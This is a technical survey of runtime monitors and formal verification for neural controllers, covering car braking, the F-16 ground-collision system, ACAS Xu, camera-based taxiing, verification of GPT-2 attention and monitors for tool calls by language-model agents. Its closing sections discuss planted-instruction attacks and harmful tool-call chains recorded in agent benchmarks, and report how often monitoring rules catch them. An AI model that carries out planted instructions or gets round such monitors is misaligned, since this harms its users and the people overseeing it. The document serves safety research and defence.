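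Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In most cases it didn't need to stop, because slowing down gave her time to get past. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse. Still, the NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection. After the crash, Uber made the system available during automated driving.

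A brake module could apply whichever command is stronger. This rule resolves conflicts between two braking systems, but the car then brakes for false alarms from either one. The rule doesn't help when one system commands a swerve to the left and the other a swerve to the right, or when one commands the car to stay put and the other commands it to clear the lane. Engineers have to rank such commands in advance, and the right ranking may depend on the situation.

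### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the aviation standard's main example, has a much better record. It protects against crashes of undamaged aircraft whose pilots are unconscious, disoriented or distracted. DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012) reports 34 such crashes of US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

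Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes how the system uses the aircraft's navigation data, a model of the aircraft's performance and a digital map of the terrain to predict whether a collision is imminent. If one is, the system rolls the wings level at the last instant and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

How late the last instant is can be estimated for a simple case. Suppose the aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 250 m/s with its wings already level. One g of the pull offsets the aircraft's weight, so about 4g bends its path upwards, along a circle with a radius of

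250² / (4 × 9.8) ≈ 1,590 m.

The aircraft loses 1,590 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 213 metres, of height before it levels out, so the system has to act at that height plus a buffer for delays and errors. Each extra second of buffer would raise the threshold by 125 metres, and more of the pilot's deliberate low flying would trigger the system.

Earlier systems gave far too many warnings. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) identifies this as the systems' main limitation, because pilots quickly learned to ignore the warnings. The designers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*. Acting late helps prevent nuisance warnings because an alert pilot will normally have pulled up already,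 so an activation nearly always means that the pilot isn't going to.

According to Edwards Air Force Base, the developers tested the system with more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in a 2010 project, and later adjusted the predicted paths and height buffers to provide protection in more situations with fewer nuisances. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) lists further requirements under the heading "do no harm". The recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or send it out of control, and the pilot must be able to intervene.

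Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The head of the company's Israeli division gave the same figures as a minimum when she announced that Israel's F-16s would receive the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin's undated page still refers to 2020 as a future year, so the company may not have updated the count for years. The count also leaves out an F-22 that the system pulled out of an upside-down dive, a save that Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes as confirmed.

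The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of these fatal accidents. A count of saves can't confirm that figure, because it leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent and the times the system interrupted a pilot needlessly.

### Why the ground is an easier hazard than a street

Auto GCAS needs no neural network because the ground doesn't move and the aircraft carries a map of it. The system doesn't have to recognise anything or predict what anyone else will do. Mapping was an obstacle at first. According to Air Combat Command, the system became fully functional in the early 1990s only after years of testing and improvements in digital mapping.

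The aircraft's system also fails independently of the pilot it guards, because a pilot who faints doesn't disturb the navigation data. In a car, the perception system and the collision monitor often work from the same tracked objects. Pulling up is also nearly always safe because there is usually nothing above the aircraft, whereas a car has no direction that is nearly always empty.

Even in aircraft, runtime assurance becomes harder when there is a second hazard. The quickest way to avoid another aircraft may be to dive, which a ground-collision system must prevent. Lockheed Martin and the US government developed a separate system against mid-air collisions and then had to integrate it with the ground-collision system, Auto GCAS. The research behind Auto GCAS alone took nearly three decades, and it covered only one hazard and one recovery manoeuvre.

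## Can a proof about the network and a runtime check be joined?

Researchers have joined proofs about networks with runtime checks in several ways, mostly for aircraft and mostly with small networks. They have tried both methods on two aircraft tasks, which show what each method contributes. The ACAS Xu networks steer an aircraft away from another aircraft, and a different network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images.

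### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Every second, ACAS Xu gives an unmanned aircraft one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a left or right turn at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The original design looked up the advisory in a table of about 4 gigabytes. The 45 networks, with 300 neurons each, are a compressed copy of that table. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft are at the same altitude (nine values).

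Each property that Katz and colleagues proved covers one call of one network, so it doesn't cover what another of the 45 networks advises a second later. Suppose a verifier has shown that the networks always advise a turn when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Advice to turn left and then right satisfies this property both times, but may put the aircraft back on its old course.

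Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop instead. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favoured the networks. They counted a collision whenever the two aircraft came within 500 feet (152 metres) of each other at the same altitude.

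Their method rounds all positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the networks receive them, then searches backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small sets. The first attempt used 1,267,200 of them.
2. For each set and each advisory, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and keep the states in which they really give that advisory.
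4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter ends in this set of collisions. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres), where every encounter starts, it has found a collision course.

This proof needs no access to the weights, because rounding leaves a finite set of possible inputs and the network can be run on every one. Whether the method is practical depends much more on the number of measurements than on the network's size, so it suits an encounter described by a few numbers but would be hopeless for camera images.

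The search usually found a collision course within a minute, and the same starting positions also led to collisions with the original networks, without any rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back into that path. In another, the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. The two angles are the same direction but very different inputs to the network, and Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision.

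Random testing would easily have missed such cases. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 collisions on average. When the altitude difference was shrinking, there was about one collision in 21 million encounters.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (305 to 366 m/s). The proof took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. However, this range is close to the speed of sound, and few drones fly that fast. At 964 feet per second, the original networks can again cause a collision. The proof also applies only if engineers install the rounding in the aircraft, which slightly reduces performance.

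Bak and Tran didn't run the search on the lookup table, so the collisions may come from the compression or from the table itself.

### A lookup table where the network fails

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* describes a hybrid design that uses the ACAS-Xu lookup table as the specification. Authorities have already accepted the table, so engineers only have to show that the networks give the same advice, rather than work out which properties are enough for collision avoidance. The networks are attractive because they are much smaller. The table takes up 4 gigabytes, more than most memory approved for aircraft can hold, while Pagetti (2023) puts the networks at 3 megabytes.

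The engineers divide the possible encounters into boxes along the table's own grid lines. For each box, a verifier determines every advisory that the network can give there. The network passes if

advisories of the network in the box ⊆ advisories of the table in the box.

DeepPoly, a fast but incomplete verifier, gives a definite result for most boxes, and the complete verifiers Reluplex and Planet check the rest. In flight, a small program determines which box the current encounter falls into. If the network passed verification for that box, the aircraft follows the network's output. Otherwise it follows a stored extract of the table.

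The engineers tested this with both aircraft at the same altitude and at fixed speeds, which left 304,000 boxes. DeepPoly needed about a quarter of an hour for each design, and the complete verifiers needed between 48 and 63 hours. For two designs the engineers had trained themselves, the failed boxes took up only about 4 kilobytes, which is about 170 boxes at 24 bytes each. The older networks from the Reluplex study failed in roughly 40,000 boxes. The engineers had trained theirs on the whole table and encouraged overfitting, which is normally a fault but makes sense when the aim is to copy a table.

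If speeds vary, there are about 36.8 billion boxes. If verification time grew in proportion, one such computer would need more than 600 years. The engineers argue that the speeds they fixed are usually the worst case and that slower aircraft mostly get similar advice, but this argument doesn't prove the result for other speeds.

The guarantee is also only that, in every verified box, the aircraft receives advice that the table could have given for a very similar encounter. Determining whether that advice prevents a collision requires analysing the closed loop. Bak and Tran's backward search could help with this because it only needs to run the controller, which can be a network, a table or a mixture of the two.

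### Taxiing by camera

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing network that takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft, which must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

A backward search fails here because nobody can list the images that belong to one position. Light, weather and skid marks all change them. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, therefore replaced both the camera and the network with a table of error rates. They ran the network on 11,108 images with known positions and sorted the angles into three ranges:

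| True heading | Estimated as straight | Estimated as turned to side A | Estimated as turned to side B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Turned to side A | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Turned to side B | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

With a similar table for the distance, a program called a probabilistic model checker can calculate the chance that the aircraft ever leaves its limits. The tables would be no larger for a network with a thousand times as many weights. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals, because the error rates are estimates.

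Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their result depends on the test images being representative of those in service. Their model also treats errors in successive images as independent. If an aircraft stays turned to side B, the model gives five wrong estimates in a row a probability of 0.484⁵, or about 2.7%. But if a shadow causes the first error, the shadow will probably still be there for the next four images, and the true probability could be as high as 48%. Long runs of errors are what take an aircraft off a taxiway, so the calculated risk may be much too low.

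*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) analyses the worst case for the same system, where the network's estimates can be arbitrarily wrong. A program calculates the weakest assumption, the least strict condition on the estimates that still keeps the aircraft within its limits. In an example from Pasareanu's *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to one side and its heading is off by more than 11.66 degrees. The network may then estimate that the position is central or that the heading is straight, but not both, and it must never estimate the wrong side. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish these harmless errors from the dangerous ones.

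Nobody can prove that TaxiNet satisfies this condition for every image a camera might record. Pasareanu therefore turns the condition into a runtime monitor, which puts the aircraft into a fail-safe state if the sequence of estimates violates it. The monitor works without the aircraft's true position because the simplified model fixes where the aircraft starts and how it responds to steering, so the estimates determine its position. But a real aircraft on a slippery taxiway could end up somewhere else.

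The probabilistic analysis estimates how often the system fails under familiar conditions. The worst-case analysis also covers unfamiliar light and weather, but it gives a condition under which the system is safe instead of a failure rate, and the monitor may stop an aircraft that was in no danger.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tried a guard that applies a set of rules to the network's neuron activity to predict when an estimate will be wrong. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images. When it rejects an image, the system takes another, and after a set number of rejections the system stops or hands over to the pilot. Taking another image can help with a momentary glitch, but a second image of the same shadow is unlikely to be better.

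### Putting a model in place of the camera

Another way to close the loop is to model the camera. Sydney Katz and colleagues (2022) trained a second network to generate plausible runway images from the aircraft's position and a few extra numbers. This network and the taxiing network together form a single network with a handful of inputs, which a verifier can analyse together with the aircraft's motion.

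A proof of this kind covers only the images that the generator can produce. If the generator was trained on images without afternoon shadows, the proof probably doesn't cover images with them, and a reader couldn't tell this from the proof. Pasareanu groups this study with others that either give no guarantees or don't scale to large networks.

For aircraft landing, *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) instead uses a mathematical model of how the aircraft's position determines the image. The paper uses this model to turn closed-loop safety into a set of robustness queries that ordinary verifiers can answer. An explicit model is easier to inspect than a trained generator, but it has to leave out most of what a real camera records.

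Testing doesn't need such a model if a simulator can supply the images. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched for failures of Boeing's system, traced their causes and retrained the network. This eliminated several kinds of failure, though a search can't show that none are left.

### NASA's monitor for the same task

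He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, first explored a camera-based system of this kind in a flight simulator, then turned the weaknesses they found into monitoring rules. Some of the rules are:

| Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Run only between 9:00 and 14:30 | Avoid bad light |
| The estimates must not stay constant for long | Detect a network that has stopped responding |
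| The estimates must not jump around | Detect erratic output |
| The aircraft must not be far to the right and pointing right for more than 10 seconds | Stop it before it leaves the runway |
| Change networks if dirt covers certain parts of the image | Use the network that copes better |

The first rule exists because the network was trained only on images from 9 a.m. In the afternoon, the aircraft's own shadow fell on the runway and the system almost stopped working. He and Schumann write that performance drops after 2 p.m., so the rule's last half hour seems too permissive. The second rule would catch a frozen camera image, which can satisfy Yang and Wang's confidence rule indefinitely.

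The design follows the aviation standard for runtime assurance but adds a second network. One network performs better overall, while the other is less sensitive to dirt on the lens. The monitor can switch between them and uses the conventional fallback only if neither is suitable. A rule limits how often it may switch.

He and Schumann go too far when they describe the network that takes over as assured to perform safely, because the evidence for this is a statistical analysis of simulated runs. The rule about drifting to the right uses the network's own estimates, so it never applies if the network keeps reporting small, slightly varying errors while the aircraft rolls towards the edge. He and Schumann don't report how many runway departures the complete monitor would have prevented.

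### Proving that a network obeys the monitor's rule

In the earlier braking example, the network could choose any acceleration if the gap was large enough, and otherwise the car had to brake fully. A rule like this, which lists the permitted actions in each state, is called a control envelope. Runtime assurance enforces the envelope while the car drives. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) instead proves in advance that the network never chooses an action outside the envelope.

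The proof has three parts:

1. Engineers prove that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe. They use differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that control moving machines. They also find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted action preserves. For the car, it would be that the gap exceeds the braking distance.
2. A program converts the envelope into a formula that tests whether an action is permitted in a given state. Engineers could install this formula as a runtime monitor.
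3. A verifier proves that in every state that satisfies the invariant, the network's action satisfies the formula.

Each action then preserves the invariant, so the next action is safe too, however long the drive lasts. This query needs only one copy of the network, whereas a query that follows the car step by step needs 25 copies to cover a single stop from 20 m/s.

Braking distance depends on the square of the speed, but most verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues' program encloses the curves between straight lines and passes the simplified problem to an ordinary verifier. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the program checks it against the exact formula. This check involves only a few variables because the network is linear in the region around the counterexample where no ReLU switches between active and inactive.

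On a car-following task, the program took between 47 and 300 seconds. Teuber and colleagues then tested eight networks for a vertical version of the collision-avoidance task, each with 270 ReLUs, against an intruder in level flight. Two of the networks were safe, and the proofs took 17 and 21 minutes on a laptop processor. The other six were unsafe, and listing every region of unsafe behaviour took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network. The program found between 5,259 and 49,428 such regions for each. In one of these regions, the network's advice changed from climb to descend, and a near collision followed six seconds later.

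Even the two safety proofs do not cover the advisory "clear of conflict". When the intruder could climb or descend, a partial search found violations by those two networks as well. Network size is another limit. The largest network that Teuber and colleagues had handled had 270 ReLUs, which is enough for a small controller that works from measurements. Like the proofs for Simplex, the proof also depends on an accurate model of the machine.

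### Checking a safety certificate along the path ahead

A formula for a complicated machine's control barrier function is hard to find, so researchers often train a neural network to compute the function's value, which must stay at or above zero as long as the machine is safe. This network, called a neural certificate, does not guarantee safety until someone verifies that it meets the conditions for a barrier function in every state.

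Verifying a neural certificate over the whole state space gets much harder with each additional variable. If a grid needs 100 points per variable, six variables need 100⁶, or a trillion points. A single path through the same space needs only about 100. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, therefore verify the certificate while the system runs, and only in the states it might soon reach.

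At each step, the monitor calculates every state the system could reach within a chosen time, given the limits on its controls. If none of these states is unsafe, the system carries on. If some are, the monitor verifies the certificate on the part of its boundary, where its value is zero, that lies within the reachable region. If the certificate fails there, a fallback takes over. The monitor needs the certificate's weights but treats the controller as a black box.

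Henzinger and colleagues simulated one satellite approaching another. Six variables describe its position and speed, and the controller acts every 0.1 seconds. The table compares the time for full verification beforehand with the average time per step for checks that look 20 seconds ahead. In a run with a warning, the monitor found a violation of the certificate.

| Certificate network | Full verification | Online check, runs without a warning | Online check, runs with a warning |
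|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | Valid, 50 seconds | 4.1 ms | No warnings |
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | Valid, 253 seconds | 8.2 ms | No warnings |
| 8 layers of 16 neurons | No answer after 2 hours | 4.0 ms | 7.8 ms |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | Invalid, 6 seconds | 4.4 ms | 8.9 ms |

An invalid certificate can still be useful in part of the state space. With the largest network, the monitor warned in only 5 of 323 runs when it checked the states the satellite could reach within 4 seconds. When it checked 20 seconds ahead, it warned in 181 runs, because the satellite could reach many more states. A warning means that the certificate fails at some reachable state, which the satellite may never enter, so some interventions would be unnecessary.

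The guarantee requires every check to finish on time, but the published figures are averages. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that checks take longer near the certificate's boundary, where the system has the least time to spare, and that a fallback may start too late if the system is already close to leaving the safe region. The method also doesn't provide the fallback, so someone has to build it.

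### Contracts between perception and control

For a camera-based system, engineers can divide the proof at the point where an image becomes a measurement. A contract states what one component may assume and what it must then deliver. If a contract allows the perception system to overestimate the gap to an obstacle by at most 2 metres, engineers can raise the braking rule's switching distance from 27.5 to 29.5 metres. Their proof of the braking rule then holds for any perception system that satisfies the contract, whatever sensors it uses.

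The weakest assumption for TaxiNet is a contract of this kind. A program derived it from what the controller can tolerate. Pasareanu reports that the method can handle classifiers with hundreds of possible outputs, so the control side is tractable. On the perception side, the result for TaxiNet was a monitor instead of a proof, because no verifier could cover all the images.

Engineers can support a perception contract with statistics instead, but the error limit then has to hold for nearly every image. If it holds for 99.9% of images and the camera records 20 images a second, the system violates the limit every 50 seconds on average. To reduce that to once in 1,000 hours, the limit would have to hold for all but one in 72 million images. A lower success rate can be enough if the controller tolerates short errors, but the contract then has to state how long an error may last.

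### Shields only where verification failed

A shield can also be limited to the cases that a verifier couldn't settle. Henzinger and colleagues attribute this idea to Corsi and colleagues, whose "verification-guided shielding" uses verification in advance to find the regions that need a shield. The hybrid design for ACAS Xu works the same way, with the lookup table as the fallback. For one pair of speeds, it needs two to three days of verification for each design and a few kilobytes of memory. The unsafe regions listed by Teuber and colleagues' program could also determine when to use a fallback, although searching through 49,428 of them every second would take more computation.

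This saves a lot when the fallback needs much memory or computation, like a 4-gigabyte table. But the shield no longer protects against mistakes in the verification. A rounding error or a bug in the verifier could mark a dangerous region as safe, and no shield would be active there. The car's braking rule takes only a few multiplications and one comparison, so there is no good reason to switch the shield off anywhere.

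### The assurance stack

Zheng and colleagues want to combine all these kinds of evidence in their Foundation Model Assurance Stack. It is meant for vehicles, drones and robots that use foundation models, which are very large general-purpose networks. They don't expect anyone to verify such a network as a whole, but they object to treating it as a black box because engineers then can't tell how an error in perception leads to a wrong decision and a dangerous movement.

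One proposed answer is to have the network build an explicit world model, a list of the objects around the vehicle with their positions, relations and uncertainties. Along with a label such as "pedestrian", a detector should supply the evidence for the label, the place and time to which it applies, and the conditions under which it is reliable. When those conditions don't hold, it should report "unknown". Planners, contracts and monitors can then refer to pedestrians and distances instead of pixels.

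Before the system runs, the architecture defines the world model and the contracts, testing searches for situations in which the system fails, and verification proves properties of the parts that are simple enough to verify. During operation, a Simplex design uses the verified properties to define the limits and the test results to help set the thresholds at which the fallback takes over. Foundation models may draft specifications or monitoring rules, but an independent checker has to accept each draft.

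The disagreement with Yang and Wang is narrower than it sounds. A world model makes the network's outputs more informative, but a monitor can use it without access to the network's weights, so most of the runtime layer would still count as black-box assurance. Zheng and colleagues reject the practice of leaving the network's interface as it is and adding a monitor afterwards.

Parts of the stack exist. Zheng and colleagues cite an emergency braking system in which researchers verified the neural controller together with a model of the car, and a drone landing system that reasons about an explicit description of the ground. But their paper is a research agenda and reports no test of the whole stack.

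Engineers also have no method yet for combining the evidence. A proof about the planner may depend on a contract supported by statistical evidence, and the fallback's threshold may come from a simulator. Zheng and colleagues rightly refuse to merge these kinds of evidence into a single confidence score, but they don't say how an engineer should use them to support a claim about the whole vehicle, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents.

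They hope that engineers could replace a network and recheck only the contracts that the change affects. This works if the contracts cover everything the rest of the system depends on. Suppose a contract limits only the share of wrong estimates, and the new network makes as many errors as the old one, but in runs of several seconds instead of one image at a time. Both networks satisfy the contract, but a controller that was safe with the old one could steer off the taxiway with the new one.

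The largest gap is between the world model and the world. Zheng and colleagues concede that later reasoning can be formally correct about a wrong world model, and they list comparison between sensors among the unsolved problems. Until someone solves that problem, their design has the weakness that contributed to the Cruise crash. If the perception network leaves a pedestrian out of the world model, neither the planner nor the monitor can take the pedestrian into account, because both rely on that model.

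## Does either approach work for language models and agents?

No verifier can yet prove a useful property of a whole modern language model, the kind of network behind chatbots. Monitors do better with agents, programs that use a language model to choose actions such as sending an email or paying a bill. An agent acts through other software, so a monitor can read exactly what it is about to do without having to interpret a camera image. Neither approach can establish in general that the text a model writes is true or harmless.

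### Proofs about attention in GPT-2

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. In the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, an embedding has 768 numbers. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and the model then scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token.

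GPT-2 and most later language models are transformers. A transformer's layers contain attention heads, which combine information from different tokens. For each token, a head gives that token and every earlier one a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

Bound propagation gives loose bounds for attention because each head multiplies numbers that depend on the same input. Suppose both numbers equal x, which lies between −1 and 1. Their product x² lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic treats the two numbers as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 1.

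*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this loss by keeping such products as polynomials for as long as possible. It also uses the fact that the shares add up to 1. Suppose the bounds on three tokens' shares are 0.5 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.5, and 0.1 to 0.3. Taken separately, these bounds allow the first two tokens to tie at 0.5. But since the first has at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.1, the second can have at most 0.4, so the first token always has the largest share.

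Zhang and colleagues applied the method to the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. They asked whether two things would stay the same if every number in every embedding could change by up to the radius: which token gets the largest share of a head's attention, and which token the model predicts next.

| Property | Radius | Certified | No counterexample found by attack |
|---|---|---|---|
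| Largest share, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| Largest share, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| Next token, compared with the 20 likeliest | 0.002 | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Next token, compared with the whole vocabulary | 0.002 | 20 of 50 | Not reported |

CROWN, the linear-bound method, certified 43.5% in the first layer but only 0.2% in the second, where the inputs were just eight tokens long.

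Another test used 60 sentences with a repeated name to examine two first-layer heads that earlier researchers had linked to such repetitions. One head picked out the repeated name in all 60 unmodified sentences. Zhang and colleagues certified this for all 60 at a radius of 0.0005 and for 95% at 0.001, but for none at 0.002. The other head picked out the name in 36 of the unmodified sentences, and they could certify only one sentence at the smallest radius.

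Only the first-layer figures are strictly proven. For deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues replace the earlier layers with a linear approximation, estimate its largest error from samples, and multiply that estimate by a safety factor. They still call the results sound, but samples can miss the point where the error is largest. Attacks on 450 combinations of input and radius, across two models, found no false certificate, which is good evidence, but a proof would also have to cover untested points.

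The method also slows down as models grow. For a GPT-2 with 355 million weights, it took about 45 minutes per input and certified 41.1% of second-layer queries at a radius of 0.0005. Some open models now have thousands of times as many weights as the smallest GPT-2.

### Why distance is a poor stand-in for meaning

According to Zhang and colleagues, a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. The region around a sentence therefore contains no other sentence of the same length, and running the model is enough to find its output for the original sentence. The certificate would cover small numerical disturbances, such as rounded embeddings, but not a change to even one word.

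A larger radius would include other words, but often ones with different meanings. Models learn embeddings from the contexts in which words appear, and "hot" and "cold" appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings can be close although their meanings are opposite. Distance is also a poor guide to meaning for whole sentences. Adding the single word "not" to "the patient is allergic to penicillin" reverses its meaning, while "Penicillin makes this patient ill" means nearly the same as the original but has a different word in every position. When two sentences differ in length, there is no obvious way to measure the distance between them.

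The text benchmark in the annual verification contest uses two small sentence classifiers and leaves out most of a language model. A separate embedding step first turns each sentence into the 30 numbers that the classifiers receive, and no verifier analyses that step. If the embedding places two sentences with opposite meanings close together, a proof of local robustness may guarantee that both get the same label, which is wrong for one of them.

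Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, choose a region that makes more linguistic sense. For each token, they use the smallest convex region that contains the embeddings of its synonyms. Ten words with five choices each give almost 10 million sentences, and one combined region covers all of them, along with points that correspond to no word. The synonyms come from a dictionary, and some may not fit the sense a word has in the sentence.

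Replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21% of tests. This suggests that the model isn't very robust, but some of the changes may be harmless. For example, "good" and "great" are both reasonable after "the film was". A verifier would need an output condition that accepts either word and rejects "terrible", so it would need to define when words have the same meaning for both the network's inputs and its outputs.

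Ladner and Althoff state that verifiers can't yet carry such a region through a full language model. The bounds become too loose as they pass through the attention heads and other layers, and the model may be too large for one query. So they analyse one layer at a time, using regions built from sample runs. They check whether a simpler network, used to interpret a layer, computes nearly the same thing as the part it replaces. Training the simpler network for verification reduced the proved error by about 90% for one GPT-2 layer. Even so, of the 20 features most active on the original sentence, only two or three provably stayed in the top 20 under the permitted changes. A monitor that uses such features could therefore give different results for sentences with the same meaning.

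They propose to join the layers into one proof by showing that every output region fits inside the next layer's input region. For the GPT-2 layer they report on, the input region was about five times too small.

### What theory says about transformers

Earlier proofs show that verifying a ReLU network is NP-hard. Transformers contain the same kind of layers, so verifying a transformer that uses ReLUs in them is at least as hard in the worst case. No complete method can therefore be fast on every transformer unless P equals NP.

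Verifying a language model is even harder without access to its weights. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sound black-box verifier may have to run the model on every permitted text. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts.

Agarwal and colleagues hope to avoid this by translating a transformer into a weighted automaton, a simpler machine with a finite number of states that existing methods can analyze. Their translation is approximate and covers a simplified transformer with one layer, while the smallest GPT-2 has twelve. It also starts from a table with an entry for every pair of texts up to a chosen length. With a realistic vocabulary, that table grows as explosively as the list of texts.

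*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem, a result about computer programs, to argue that every non-trivial alignment property is undecidable for systems that can carry out any computation, meaning that no procedure can give a correct answer for every such system. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a language model with a limit on input length, because the model has finitely many possible inputs, though there are far too many to check in practice. An agent that can write programs and store files comes closer to the theorem's assumptions. Even so, engineers may be able to prove a property of a particular agent, especially if they build the surrounding software so that the property holds whatever the model does.

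### Turning a rule into a monitor of tool calls

An agent acts through tools, which are functions such as "read file" or "send email". To call one, the model names it and supplies details such as the recipient. A monitor placed between the model and the tools can block a call before it runs. It can enforce a rule such as "after reading a confidential file, send nothing outside the company" because it controls every action that would break the rule.

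In temporal logic, the rule is

G(send_outside → ¬O read_confidential).

G means "always", as before, and O means "at some earlier moment". The monitor needs to remember only whether the agent has read a confidential file. This value starts as "no" and changes to "yes" at the first such file. Here it is applied to five calls:

| Step | Tool call | Confidential file read so far? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
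| 1 | Read the canteen menu | No | Allow |
| 2 | Email the caterer, who is outside the company | No | Allow |
| 3 | Read the salary list, marked confidential | Yes | Allow |
| 4 | Email a colleague inside the company | Yes | Allow |
| 5 | Email the caterer again | Yes | Block |

Steps 2 and 5 may be identical calls, so a filter that checked one call at a time would have to treat them the same way. The size of the network makes no difference, as with the monitors for cars.

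Step 5 may well be a false alarm, because the email might only confirm the number of lunches. A more precise rule would block the email only if it revealed something from the salary list. But checking whether a summary reveals something requires interpreting its meaning, which this monitor can't do. The rule also relies on two lists that someone has to maintain, one of confidential files and one of tools that can send data outside.

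Developers can also check some agents before they run, without verifying the language model. Many agents follow a workflow, a fixed graph of steps in which the model fills in the details. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called AgentProof that checks whether every path through such a graph obeys a rule. It takes less than a second for graphs with up to 5,000 nodes. In a test on 18 workflows, 55% failed a policy that requires human approval. The method doesn't work for agents that make up their plans as they go, as most realistic agents do.

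### A test on recorded attacks

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested monitoring rules on recorded runs from existing benchmarks. AgentDojo contains ordinary runs and runs in which an attacker has planted instructions in material that the agent reads. STAC contains chains of tool calls that look harmless individually but end in a harmful action. R-Judge contains records labelled safe or unsafe.

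The monitor applied five general rules. Each requires approval before the agent takes one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a setting or device.

| Records | Number | Share that triggered an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo, ordinary tasks | 123 | 29.3% |
| STAC, attack chains | 483 | 71.8% |
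| R-Judge, unsafe records | 301 | 23.6% |
| R-Judge, safe records | 270 | 16.3% |

The AgentDojo figures are for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Across 22 sets of recorded runs from different models, detection ranged from 48.4% to 91.7%, and alarms on ordinary tasks ranged from 16.7% to 34.8%. At GPT-4o's rates, if one run in 1,000 contained a successful attack, only about one alarm in 420 would be real. Kekatos and colleagues therefore recommend using these general rules to choose runs for human review, and advise against using them to block actions automatically.

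The errors came from the rules, the classification of tools and the records, not from the monitoring software. Three established monitors, one of which has a machine-checked proof of its algorithm, flagged the same 347 STAC chains. When Kekatos and colleagues tried other ways to sort AgentDojo's tools into risky and harmless ones, the alarm rate on ordinary tasks ranged from 26% to 44%.

Missing approvals explain much of the poor precision. In AgentDojo the user sends only one message, at the start, and so can't approve anything the agent later proposes. The rule "no payment without approval" therefore forbids all payments. In the banking tasks, the five rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of ordinary runs, because banking agents are meant to pay bills. A list of risky words would have given the same results without temporal logic.

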